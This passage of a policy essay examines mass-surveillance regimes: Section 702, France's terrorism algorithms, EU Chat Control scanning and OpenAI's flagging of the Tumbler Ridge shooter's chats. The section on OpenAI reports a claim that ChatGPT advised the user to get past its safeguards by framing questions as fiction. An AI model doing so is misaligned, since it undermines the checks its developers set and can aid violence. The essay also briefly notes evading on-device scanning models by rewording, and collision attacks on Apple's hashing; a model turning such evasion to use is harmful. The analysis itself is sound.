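Snowden's disclosures also let researchers look for a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined monthly traffic to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. His data ran from January 2012 to August 2014, so he could compare the level and trend of traffic before and after the disclosures began in June 2013.

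Views of these articles fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the method of comparison, and their trend changed from rising to falling. Traffic to comparison groups, including some of Wikipedia's most popular articles, did not show the same change, so a general fall in Wikipedia use is an unlikely explanation.

Penney's study used only total views, so it could not show who stopped reading, why they stopped, or how many of them were Americans. Some of the later decline may also reflect fading interest in the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who studied Google searches in 11 countries, found a much smaller fall of around 5% in searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

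Together, the studies make it likely that some people avoided lawful reading, but they do not reliably estimate how many. They also cannot show how people would behave if all messages were monitored. People might be more cautious if they knew that software read every private message and could prompt a police visit. They might also get used to it, which would reduce the measurable effect without making their conversations any more private.

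The disclosures also changed companies' behaviour. WhatsApp, for example, finished introducing end-to-end encryption for all its users in 2016, which made bulk interception less useful.

### The dispute over renewal

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how Congress repeatedly postponed its expiry for short periods while members argued about changes. Congress then failed to agree on another extension, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Collection continues because a one-year certification, which the court approved in March 2026, remains valid despite the lapse. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the certification runs until 17 March 2027.

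Distrust of the people in charge contributed to the lapse. In the spring, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official and political loyalist, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for a short period. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for renewal then collapsed. The law had not changed, but members of Congress had become more worried about who would use it, a concern that would also apply to message monitoring.

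In November, the heads of national intelligence, the CIA and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore Section 702 of FISA, warning that delay would put lives at risk. Some members want to attach it to the annual defence bill before January, when a new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, as saying that waiting would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. More than 25 civil-society groups object to using the defence bill and want Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' data without a court order. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* listed the outcome as undecided on 4 December.

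The main disagreement is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for an American. A federal district court ruled in 2025 that it does, but the surveillance court has taken a different view. Opponents say a warrant rule would slow urgent investigations. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that the reform bill it supports makes an exception for emergencies, and that agents with good evidence against someone could usually get a warrant.

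Such a rule would have stopped most of the improper searches described above, if agents had obeyed it. It would be harder to apply to universal message monitoring, which is meant to find people before there is any evidence against them. A judge could decide whether an analyst may learn the name behind a flagged message, but by then the software would already have read everyone's conversations.

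## France's terrorism algorithms: how the permitted purposes grew

In July 2015, the French Parliament authorised an intelligence technique known as "the algorithm", in which software checks the metadata passing through phone and internet networks for behaviour that might reveal a terrorist nobody yet suspects. The NSA said it never ran this kind of search on its store of American phone records. Universal message monitoring would have the same aim as the French technique, but it would read what people write to each other, which the French algorithms may not do. Parliament has since widened the purposes for which the intelligence services may use the technique and the data the software may check.

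### From a request to a name

The current rules are in Article 32 of *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (Journal officiel, 2026), a law mainly about defence spending. They set out six steps:

1. One of France's six specialised intelligence services asks for an algorithm and proposes what it should look for.
2. The CNCTR, an independent commission that oversees surveillance, gives the prime minister its opinion within 30 days, or 45 if the software will use web addresses.
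3. The prime minister authorises the algorithm and specifies its parameters.
4. The GIC, an office under the prime minister, runs it on the networks. The intelligence services cannot see the data, and the GIC must immediately destroy whatever the software does not flag.
5. The software produces an alert, which carries no name.
6. After another CNCTR opinion, the prime minister or a delegate may authorise the GIC to identify the person and collect related data. The service may use this data for 60 days.

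The prime minister can reject the CNCTR's opinion, but the algorithm then cannot start until a special panel of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has ruled. The same applies if the CNCTR misses its deadline, and the prime minister cannot bypass the court by claiming urgency. The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the service must report how many detections the algorithm made and how relevant they were, so officials have the figures they would need to estimate its precision.

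The best public account of how the algorithms work comes from France's parliamentary intelligence delegation (Délégation parlementaire au renseignement, 2026), eight members of parliament who can see secret material. The delegation examined the parameters of some of the algorithms and described them as finite lists of instructions with narrow criteria, based on the intelligence services' experience. By this description, they are more like the criteria for screening air passengers than like a language model. The parameters are secret, but an algorithm might, for instance, flag a device that visits a terrorist group's website and then starts using a messaging service the group recommends.

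### What the algorithms have found

The services have put eight algorithms into operation since 2017, and six are still running. Two of the eight began in 2025, and the delegation expected more in 2026. Each takes about eighteen months to design and requires a lot of staff time. The delegation called the results "uneven" and said some algorithms had not produced what the services hoped for.

It did not publish the number of alerts, the number of people identified or any example of an attack prevented. Without this information, nobody outside the system can work out the algorithms' precision or benefit. The omission does not prove that the algorithms have failed, since secrecy rules bind the delegation and a foiled plot may be hard to describe without revealing how the services found it. But the American oversight board also worked with secret files, and it published how many cases the phone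 records had affected and in what way.

The delegation thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions, because the algorithms take time to calibrate and Parliament has changed the rules repeatedly. That is reasonable for the two algorithms from 2025 and for the newer purposes, but less convincing for terrorism, where the services have been using the technique for nine years.

In 2020 the services said the early results were limited partly because the software could analyse too little data, and the following year Parliament let it use full web addresses as well. Poor results had helped to end the phone-records programme in the United States, but in France they became an argument for giving the software more data. The services could be right, because a detector that lacks informative data will find little. But they could give the same explanation after every disappointing result, so it is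 hard to say what evidence would persuade them to give up the technique.

More metadata may not be enough either, since the delegation itself says that metadata cannot replace the content of messages. It reports that people send 97% of mobile-phone messages through messaging apps, and that end-to-end encryption protects 60 to 80% of those. To read them, the services usually have to hack the phone or computer. The CNCTR gave 2,418 opinions on requests to do this in 2020 and 5,715 in 2024, when it gave 14,316 on ordinary wiretaps. The delegation wants the messaging companies to provide access to encrypted messages instead, but only those of named people and under the rules that govern wiretaps.

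The politicians on the delegation sympathise with the intelligence services and have seen their secrets. They support automatic analysis of everyone's metadata, but ask for content only when there is a suspect. Universal message monitoring would remove that distinction. The access they want might also make the distinction easier to remove, depending on how it is designed, because an app that can hand over one person's messages on request might be able to hand over everyone's.

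### Why a web address reveals content

A record showing that a phone connected to a search engine at 9.14 p.m. is metadata, but the full address of the results page usually includes the words the person typed, such as "symptoms of depression" or "how to leave my husband". The address of a news article often contains its headline. French regulators call web addresses "mixed" data because one part directs the traffic and another can show what someone read or wrote.

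The obvious compromise would be to let the software process only the first part of a web address. The delegation rejected this as technically impractical and said it would make the technique much less useful. The second objection suggests that the services want web addresses largely because they show what people are reading.

Under the 2026 law, the software may look for a full address only if it meets one of three conditions. The law committee of the French Senate gives examples of each in *Actualisation de la programmation militaire* (Sénat, 2026):

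- The address leads to material connected with one of the threats, such as a terrorist group's website.
- There are serious reasons to think that people use the page or service for one of the threats. The committee's example is a search-engine query containing revealing keywords.
- The address has technical features that reveal a threat, such as a pattern typical of a particular kind of cyberattack.

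These conditions limit what the software may look for, but to find the few people who visit a terrorist group's website, it still has to check the addresses that everyone else visits. Some of those it flags will be students, journalists or worried parents. Penney's study of Wikipedia suggests that some readers avoid such subjects once they know the state might be watching.

Web addresses also weaken the safeguard that alerts do not name anyone. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, Green members argued that a full address can identify someone indirectly. For instance, the address of a personal account page may contain the user's name, so an alert could reveal who the person is before anyone has authorised their identification.

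It isn't clear how many full addresses the software can obtain. Most websites now encrypt their traffic, so a network company can normally see which site someone visited but not which page. The rules may therefore allow more than the technology can do, unless websites or other companies provide the addresses.

### From one purpose to four

Parliament first authorized the technique only as an experiment, six months after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The table shows what the law allowed after each change.

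| Date | Permitted purposes | Full web addresses | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Terrorism | No | Experimental |
| July 2021 | Terrorism | Yes | Permanent |
| July 2024 | Terrorism, foreign interference, threats to national defence | Yes | New purposes until July 2028 |
| June 2025, after the Constitutional Council's ruling | Terrorism, foreign interference, threats to national defence | No | New purposes until July 2028 |
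| August 2026 | Terrorism, foreign interference, threats to national defence, organised crime | Yes, under three conditions | All purposes except terrorism until July 2029 |

Parliament twice postponed the end of the 2015 experiment before making the technique permanent in 2021. The Constitutional Council, which decides whether laws comply with the French constitution, ruled on other parts of the 2021 law but not on the provision about web addresses. That provision therefore stood for four years without the Council's review.

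The Council was able to rule in 2025, when Parliament tried to extend the algorithms to organised crime in a law against drug trafficking. On 12 June, in decision 2025-885 DC, it struck down both the extension and the existing permission to use web addresses. According to the Senate committee, the Council objected that processing the addresses allowed large-scale analysis of data that could reveal the content of people's communications, and that Parliament had not limited this tightly enough. According to the official commentary on the decision, quoted by the delegation, the Council wanted Parliament to define the permitted data much more precisely instead of relying on the CNCTR to prevent abuse, and did not mean to ban the use of web addresses permanently.

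The government brought both measures back ten months later, in a bill of 8 April 2026. It added the three conditions on web addresses but kept the wording on organised crime almost unchanged. Organised crime here means trafficking in drugs, arms or explosives, and handling or laundering the proceeds, where the offence carries a ten-year prison sentence.

The Constitutional Council ruled on the new law on 6 August 2026, in decision 2026-907 DC, and the president signed it ten days later. *France's Updated LPM Is Law* (2026), in the defence newsletter Großwald, reported that the Council had "cleared" the law. Article 32, on algorithms, appears in the Journal officiel with nothing marked as struck out, so the provisions on organised crime and web addresses are back in force. The published law does not show whether the Council examined this article or attached conditions to how officials must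 interpret it. The Council often rules only on the articles that someone has challenged, and people can contest the others later.

Under the new law, the services will lose the right on 1 July 2029 to use algorithms against foreign interference, threats to national defence and organised crime, unless Parliament renews it. Their right to use web addresses against terrorism has no end date.

### The argument over mass surveillance

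The CNCTR denies that the technique is mass surveillance. In its annual report for 2024, which the Senate committee quotes, it said it wanted to dispel the fears that the word "algorithm" arouses. The delegation agrees, arguing that the technique neither builds a lasting database on the whole population nor tries to find out what large numbers of identifiable people are doing. The government said much the same when it introduced the technique in 2015.

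La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, has called the technique mass surveillance from the start. In its review of 2025, La Quadrature du Net (2026) refers to the algorithms as "black boxes" and describes its campaign against the law on drug trafficking. In an earlier submission to the Constitutional Council, La Quadrature du Net (2025) argued that the law's surveillance measures went well beyond drug trafficking. Members of parliament who had also challenged the law wrote in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale that the technique automates the "massive" collection of metadata.

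The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether surveillance begins when software checks someone's data or when an official learns the person's name. The CNCTR's position resembles Posner's argument that a computer sifting through data invades nobody's privacy. The EU's Court of Justice took a different view in October 2020, ruling in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net that this kind of analysis interferes with the rights of everyone who uses the networks. A state may therefore use such analysis only while it faces a serious threat to national security, and a court or independent body must be able to review that use and make binding decisions.

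The newest purpose may conflict with that ruling. In a later case about storing metadata, the Court held that even particularly serious crime is not equivalent to a threat to national security. If it applied the same reasoning here, France could not run these algorithms against drug traffickers, even if its own constitution allows it.

How the data is handled matters more to the risk of tyranny than what the technique is called. The NSA kept Americans' phone records for five years, so a later government could have searched them for new reasons. The GIC has to delete unflagged data at once, so a future French government would inherit the software and the network connections, but this technique would not give it an archive of everyone's past. The delegation is right that this makes the French technique considerably less dangerous, but deletion would offer little protection against a government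 that wanted to watch people from then on.

### Mission creep by act of Parliament

The expansion of the algorithms' permitted purposes is a clear case of mission creep. Parliament accepted the algorithms in 2015 because of terrorism, and the intelligence services may now use them against drug traffickers. The expansion is also lawful adaptation, since members of parliament debated and voted on each extension. The delegation mentions no case in which a service used an algorithm for a purpose the law did not yet allow. The FBI, by contrast, searched for protesters and political donors in breach of its own rules.

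Supporters have good reasons for the individual extensions. Foreign governments do interfere in French politics, and a cyberattack may leave clearer traces in metadata than a knife attack. French law also allows algorithms for only four of the seven purposes it recognises for intelligence work in general. It excludes the prevention of collective violence that seriously threatens public order, which would be the easiest purpose to use against protest movements. It also excludes the prevention of weapons proliferation, although the case for surveillance is arguably strongest there. A terrorist seeking a biological weapon would still be covered by the terrorism purpose.

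The order of events is harder to defend. Parliament added organised crime in 2026 although the delegation had just described the results as uneven. The 2024 purposes were an experiment due to end in July 2028, but the new law extends them by a year. It also requires the government to report on those purposes before 1 July 2026, a deadline that had already passed when Parliament gave the law final approval on 1 July, according to Großwald. If Parliament had been using evidence from one stage to decide on the next, it would have had the report before it voted.

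Using the algorithms against organised crime could also make them look more successful without making anyone safer from terrorism. Suppose a country of 68 million people has 100 people planning attacks and 20,000 trafficking drugs. One algorithm looks for plotters and another for traffickers. Each finds half its targets and flags one in every 100,000 innocent people, or about 680. About 7% of the first algorithm's alerts would be correct, compared with 94% of the second's. In 2029 the government could honestly report that the algorithms now work well, and Parliament would find it difficult to end the search for traffickers because it produced the best figures.

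### What the safeguards changed

The Constitutional Council did the most to limit the algorithms. Its ruling delayed their use against organised crime for fourteen months and forced Parliament to specify which web addresses the software could look for. The new law also gives the CNCTR 30 or 45 days to consider a new algorithm, up from 72 hours, and access to all the data the software uses, not just the data collected after an alert. These substantial improvements came about because an independent court could reject legislation. But the expansion still went ahead, because the Council had explained what would make the law acceptable and Parliament redrafted it accordingly.

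Opposition in Parliament had less effect. Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N°CL21*, tried to remove the third condition on web addresses because its phrase about "technical features" was too broad, but the Assembly's law committee rejected the change. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, Green members also proposed keeping web addresses out of algorithms aimed at organised crime, but the final law allows them. The committee did accept *Amendement N° CL25* (Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2026), which gives the parliamentary intelligence delegation, but not the public, a fuller version of the government's reports, with examples of the algorithms in use.

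The CNCTR can probably prevent many misuses of individual algorithms. Because somebody has to approve each identification, it can see how many alerts an algorithm produces and object if there are too many. This requirement also gives the services a reason to keep their criteria narrow, though narrower criteria miss more real targets. Overruling the commission requires the agreement of the Conseil d'État, so Green members understate its power when they complain that it only advises and that the prime minister makes the final decision.

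The CNCTR would also be harder to disable than the American oversight board, which lost its quorum when President Trump dismissed three members. The CNCTR's nine members are four parliamentarians, four judges from France's two highest courts and a telecommunications expert, so no single politician chooses most of them. But its job is to apply the law, and it cannot stop Parliament from adding another permitted purpose.

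France is due to elect a new president in spring 2027, so people who did not write these rules may be applying them for most of the period until 2029. They could most easily turn the foreign interference purpose against opponents, because governments often accuse their critics of working for another country. To do this secretly under the present law, they would have to mislead the CNCTR or persuade the Conseil d'État to overrule it. With a majority in Parliament, they could more simply amend the article again to add the prevention of collective violence to the list of permitted purposes. The GIC could then use its existing network connections to look for the organisers of protests.

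## The EU's message-scanning law: how private chats can be read

The European Union's rules on child sexual abuse, which critics call Chat Control, let companies examine the content of private messages from people nobody suspects of anything. The French algorithms are not allowed to read message content. No other group of democracies has come as close to universal message monitoring, but the EU rules still differ greatly from a system that searches all private messages for signs of terrorism. Companies do the scanning, no EU law compels them to, and the current rules exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The software also looks mostly at pictures, whereas a search for attack plans would have to read text. Outlook, Gmail and Instagram are among the services allowed to scan, according to Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026).

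### How the software recognises abuse

The oldest method finds copies of images that investigators have already confirmed as abuse. A program such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA shrinks a picture, removes the colour and turns the pattern of light and dark into a string of numbers called a hash. It then compares this hash with those of known images. Cropping or resizing a picture changes the hash only slightly, so the program accepts near matches. If a picture has no match, the program gives no information about what it shows.

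Hash matching cannot find new images, so some companies also use classifiers trained on examples of abuse. Other classifiers search text for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child. They rate a conversation on several characteristics, combine these ratings into a probability and flag the highest scores for human review. The law restricts this method more tightly. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2026), a June draft that reused most of an expired law, allows software to detect suspicious patterns in text but not to "deduce the substance of the content". It gives an age difference between the users as an example of a risk factor. A language model looking for attack plans would have to work out what the messages mean, which this rule forbids.

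The draft also requires a person to confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. A match with a known image can go to the authorities without that check.

### How often the scanners are wrong

The best figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which compiles disclosures from five companies. Three of the companies gave usable error rates, but each calculated them differently.

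| Company | What counts as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (known images) | Flagged items that reviewers rejected | 1.14% | 0.54% |
| Meta (abuse material) | Removed items restored after a complaint | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Yubo (new images and grooming) | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |

Google's 2024 figure means that reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 flagged items. Meta's rate is probably too low because it leaves out wrongly flagged people who did not complain or whose complaints failed.

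Hash matching is extremely accurate because the program only has to recognise copies of images already on a list. The Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. Nobody could draw up a similar list of attack plans, since each plotter writes a new one. Hash matching would not have detected the message in which one of Lee Rigby's killers said he wanted to murder a soldier.

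The Commission repeats a claim by Thorn, an American charity that makes detection software, that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both numbers can be true only if about one image in ten shows abuse, which might be true of a test collection but not of people's messages. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse, or one in 370,000. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those items would produce 9.6 million false alarms. Even if it caught all 26,000, only one flag in 370 would be right.

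Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, is the closest comparison to scanning messages for terrorist plots. In 2024, its moderators confirmed 87% of the suspected grooming cases its software flagged. That share would be much lower for terrorist plots, because they are far rarer in a whole population than grooming is on an app full of teenagers.

Human review doesn't remove every error either. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a medical appointment. Google's software flagged the images after his phone backed them up, and a reviewer who didn't know why he had taken them agreed that they showed abuse. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

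### What the reports led to

The companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that forwards them to police around the world. It received about 950,000 reports concerning the EU in 2024. That total includes reports about public posts, so it doesn't measure the results of reading private messages alone.

Germany received 205,728 reports that year. Its Federal Criminal Police Office found that 99,375 of them, or 48%, described nothing criminal under German law. American companies report some material that German law permits, so not all of these were software errors. The cause matters little to the people reported, since a company still passed their private material to the police.

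Figures the Commission publishes for Denmark show that extra reports can add little. Reports rose by 44% between 2022 and 2024, from 7,556 to 10,918, while the number of cases police opened fell by 15%, from 2,474 to 2,097. Sweden is one of only two countries that confirmed counting only convictions resulting from NCMEC reports. It recorded 232 convictions from 63,226 reports over the three years, or one for every 270. The true ratio is better, because several reports may concern one person and recent cases have not reached court.

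Police may also be slow to act. In 2023 the Swedish police ran a national operation to deal with reports they had not prioritised, some from 2018. Such delays would matter more for terrorism, because police can still use an old report to find an abuser but cannot prevent an attack that has already happened.

The number of children helped is even less certain. EU countries reported identifying 22,473 child victims in 2024, but Germany accounts for 19,344 of them, and its figure includes cases unrelated to the internet. Austria, which counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, found six. Other countries reported much higher numbers, but most did not separately count the children whom scanning had helped to find.

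The Commission concludes that scanning makes a significant contribution to protecting children. It admits that the data are insufficient to determine whether scanning is proportionate, but says there are "no indications" that it is not. That is a weak standard, because most governments did not collect the figures needed to find such indications. The Commission argues more convincingly that a count of rescued children leaves out a benefit, because removing images spares victims the knowledge that strangers are still sharing them. Finding an abuse image is therefore useful even if nobody goes to prison, whereas flagging a message about terrorism is useful only if it helps someone prevent an attack.

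### Getting round encryption

Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1 million in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the worldwide fall in reports partly to end-to-end encryption. Meta, the largest source of reports, began encrypting personal chats on Facebook Messenger by default in December 2023.

Encryption prevents scanning on the company's server because the server receives only scrambled data. The sender's phone uses a new key for each message, so the same picture produces different scrambled data every time someone sends it. The server therefore cannot use a hash of that data to recognise a picture, even one it has handled before.

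Client-side scanning avoids this by moving the check to the phone, where the picture or text is still readable:

1. An app update installs a list of hashes or a classifier on the phone.
2. The user writes a message or chooses a picture and presses send.
3. Before encrypting it, the app calculates a hash or a score.
4. If the result is below the threshold, the app encrypts the message and sends it normally.
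5. If the result is above the threshold, the app can warn the user, block the message or send a copy to the company.
6. A reviewer examines the copy and decides whether to report it.

The app could run the same check on incoming messages after decrypting them. In both cases the encryption still works, so someone who intercepts the message in transit can't read it. But the app can pass the message to a third party, which breaks the promise that only the sender and recipient can read it.

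In August 2021 Apple announced such a system, in which iPhones would check photos against a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple's staff would see nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing program from Apple's software and produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. Someone could use this method to send an innocent-looking picture that triggers an alert about the recipient. Apple postponed the plan and dropped it in December 2022. It later said that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

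Another difficulty with client-side scanning for terrorism is that plotters could evade it. A small language model can run on a modern phone, but a plotter could study it there and reword messages until it stopped flagging them, or use an app without the scanner. Ordinary users would be less likely to do this, so the system might end up scanning the messages of almost everyone except the most careful plotters.

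### From temporary exemption to permanent law

EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so companies need an exemption to scan them. Since December 2020, the ePrivacy Directive has covered online messaging and webmail as well as phone calls. The EU adopted a temporary exemption for voluntary scanning in July 2021 and later extended it until 3 April 2026.

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order services to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Rudl (2026) recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament rejected client-side scanning, as did the member states after years of negotiation. Reuters reports in *EU states back away from forcing Big Tech to detect and remove* (2025) that the governments' common position of November 2025 also dropped compulsory scanning.

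The permanent law was still unfinished when the temporary one was about to expire. Parliament at first voted 458 to 103 to extend the temporary law to August 2027, according to European Interest's *Parliament supports extending voluntary online child sexual abuse rules*. Talks with the governments then failed, and Parliament's final vote on 26 March 2026 confirmed that the exemption would expire. Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, was gravely concerned about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

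The exemption lapsed after 3 April. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. They did so openly and to protect children, but the scanning continued after its legal basis had gone, which is a warning for anyone who relies on expiry dates to control message monitoring. Collection under the American Section 702 also continued after its legal basis had gone, though for a different reason.

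In July the EU restored the exemption through Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which applies until 3 April 2028. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) notes that the regulation expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications.

The negotiators now disagree mainly about whom companies may scan. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a choice between allowing companies to scan all their users if they wish and requiring them to scan suspects. The governments favour the first option, and at least nine of them want it to cover known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches limited to known material and particular users, with a judge's approval, which would rule out universal monitoring.

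In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law, but that agreement now looks less secure. Ireland, which currently chairs the governments' side, has proposed removing explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that children are at risk unless the two sides agree "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The next negotiating session is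 due on 8 December 2026. If it fails, the temporary rules continue.

### Changing the list

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson and thirteen other computer scientists, including Schneier, is the best-known case against client-side scanning. It argues that a scanner built to find abuse images can search for anything else once someone changes its list of targets or its model. A company that cannot read its users' messages can truthfully tell a government that it has nothing to hand over. Once it installs a scanner, it can only object to using the scanner for other purposes, and a government can override that objection by law.

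Secrecy makes such a change hard to detect. Nobody can tell from a hash what picture it came from, so a phone's owner could not know whether an entry on the list represented an abuse image or a protest poster. A company operating in many countries might also face a different list from each government.

Abelson and colleagues are right about the technology, but the most accurate kind of scanner, which matches messages against a list, is much more useful for suppressing dissent than for preventing terrorism. By changing the list, the operator could find people sharing a banned leaflet, a cartoon of the president or a known propaganda video. This would not find people planning an attack, because their messages are new. To find them, the operator would have to replace the list with a model that understands text.

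Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson replied in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). Both were senior technical experts at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, though they were not setting out government policy. They thought careful design could deal with many of the risks. Child-protection groups in several countries would each keep a list of images, and a phone would search only for those that more than one group had approved. Cryptographic checks would let outsiders confirm that every phone had the approved list. If a government slipped in a political image, reviewers would see that the matches did not show abuse. For grooming, they suggested software that works entirely on the phone and could warn the child without reporting anyone.

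This works well for known abuse images, because groups in different countries can look at a picture and agree on what it shows. It works much less well for terrorism, because independent groups would not agree on whether a message supporting Palestine Action belonged on the list. British judges have disagreed about the ban itself. Outsiders could confirm that every phone had the same language model, but they could not tell from its billions of numbers everything it would flag. Reviewers would also offer less protection, since their instructions would come from the government whose requests they were supposed to check. Whatever the design, a parliament could still order a different one.

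### Is there pressure to add terrorism?

Hash matching has already spread from child abuse to terrorism, though mainly for material that people post or upload. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos, modelled on their work against child abuse. The companies acted voluntarily, though under pressure from governments. Their database shows that hash matching is easy to extend to terrorist material, but it doesn't show that governments will demand the same for private chats.

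At a meeting with Commission officials in July 2022, Europol said that "other crime areas" would benefit from detection and suggested broadening the proposed law, according to minutes that the news site Balkan Insight obtained and reported in 2023. Europol did not name the crimes in the quoted remark, so terrorism is only a plausible guess. Europol also wanted to receive the data unfiltered, arguing that even an innocent image might one day be useful. The Commission officials advised it to be realistic, and nobody has added another crime to the proposal since.

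European governments mention terrorism more often when they ask for access to suspects' messages. A month after an Islamic State supporter killed four people in Vienna in November 2020, they adopted a resolution calling for lawful access to encrypted data, partly because of terrorism. In April 2024, Europe's police chiefs also cited terrorism when they urged companies not to let encryption hide crime on their platforms. In its June 2025 plan on access to data, the Commission promised a 2026 study of technical options for encrypted messages.

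These plans mainly concern people already under investigation and do not call for universal monitoring, but they could make it easier. One way to give police a suspect's encrypted messages is to have the app copy them before encryption, and the copying function would then be on every user's phone.

EU legislators have so far resisted pressure to add new purposes better than the French Parliament, which repeatedly expanded what its terrorism algorithms could be used for. The July regulation covers only child sexual abuse, and the EU's 2021 law on terrorist content excludes private messages. The proposed permanent law has become narrower since 2022, although Ireland's latest suggestion would reverse part of that.

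Britain is closer than the EU to scanning private messages for terrorism. The *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom order scanning of private messages for child abuse, but only of public content for terrorism. The Act has real safeguards. Ofcom must obtain an expert's report, consider whether an order is necessary and proportionate, and require only technology that meets approved standards of accuracy. During the final debates, a minister also said that Ofcom could not demand scanning that was not technically feasible. This delayed the dispute over encrypted services but did not resolve it.

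Under the Act, whether content counts as public or private depends on how many people can see it, what restricts their access and how easily they can share it. A large chat group might count as public even if people need an invitation to join. Parliament could extend the terrorism power to one-to-one messages by changing only a few words. If services had already installed client-side scanners to find child abuse, the government could then ask them to update that software instead of building a new system.

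Courts might still object. In 2023 the EU governments' own lawyers warned that general scanning of private messages risked violating the essence of the right to privacy. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered an order for the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt terrorism suspects' messages. Telegram said it could not do so without weakening encryption for all its users, and the Court held that such a requirement was disproportionate. Its rulings bind Britain and every EU country. A government that wanted to search everyone's messages for attack plans would probably reply that client-side scanning leaves the encryption untouched, an argument the Court did not have to consider.

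## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: when a company reads conversations for threats

The EU's scanners mostly scan pictures, but companies that run AI chatbots already use software to scan private conversations for signs of violence. This is the closest existing test of the middle part of the universal monitoring proposal, in which a classifier flags text and people decide how to respond. The main differences are that companies run these systems by choice and that the systems scan what people write to a chatbot, not to each other. In the best-known case, OpenAI banned a Canadian teenager from ChatGPT but did not tell the police, and eight months later she committed a mass shooting.

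### What OpenAI knew

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She also injured about 25 people.

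OpenAI's software had flagged her account in June 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the chats described gun violence. According to the Wall Street Journal, as retold in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen employees reviewed them and some wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that sues OpenAI, but OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered alerting the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

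OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before it would contact the police. OpenAI closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the company has not published the conversations and refused to give them to the provincial government. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones described what it said were some of the conversations. By its account, ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The Mother Jones article did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s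 ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

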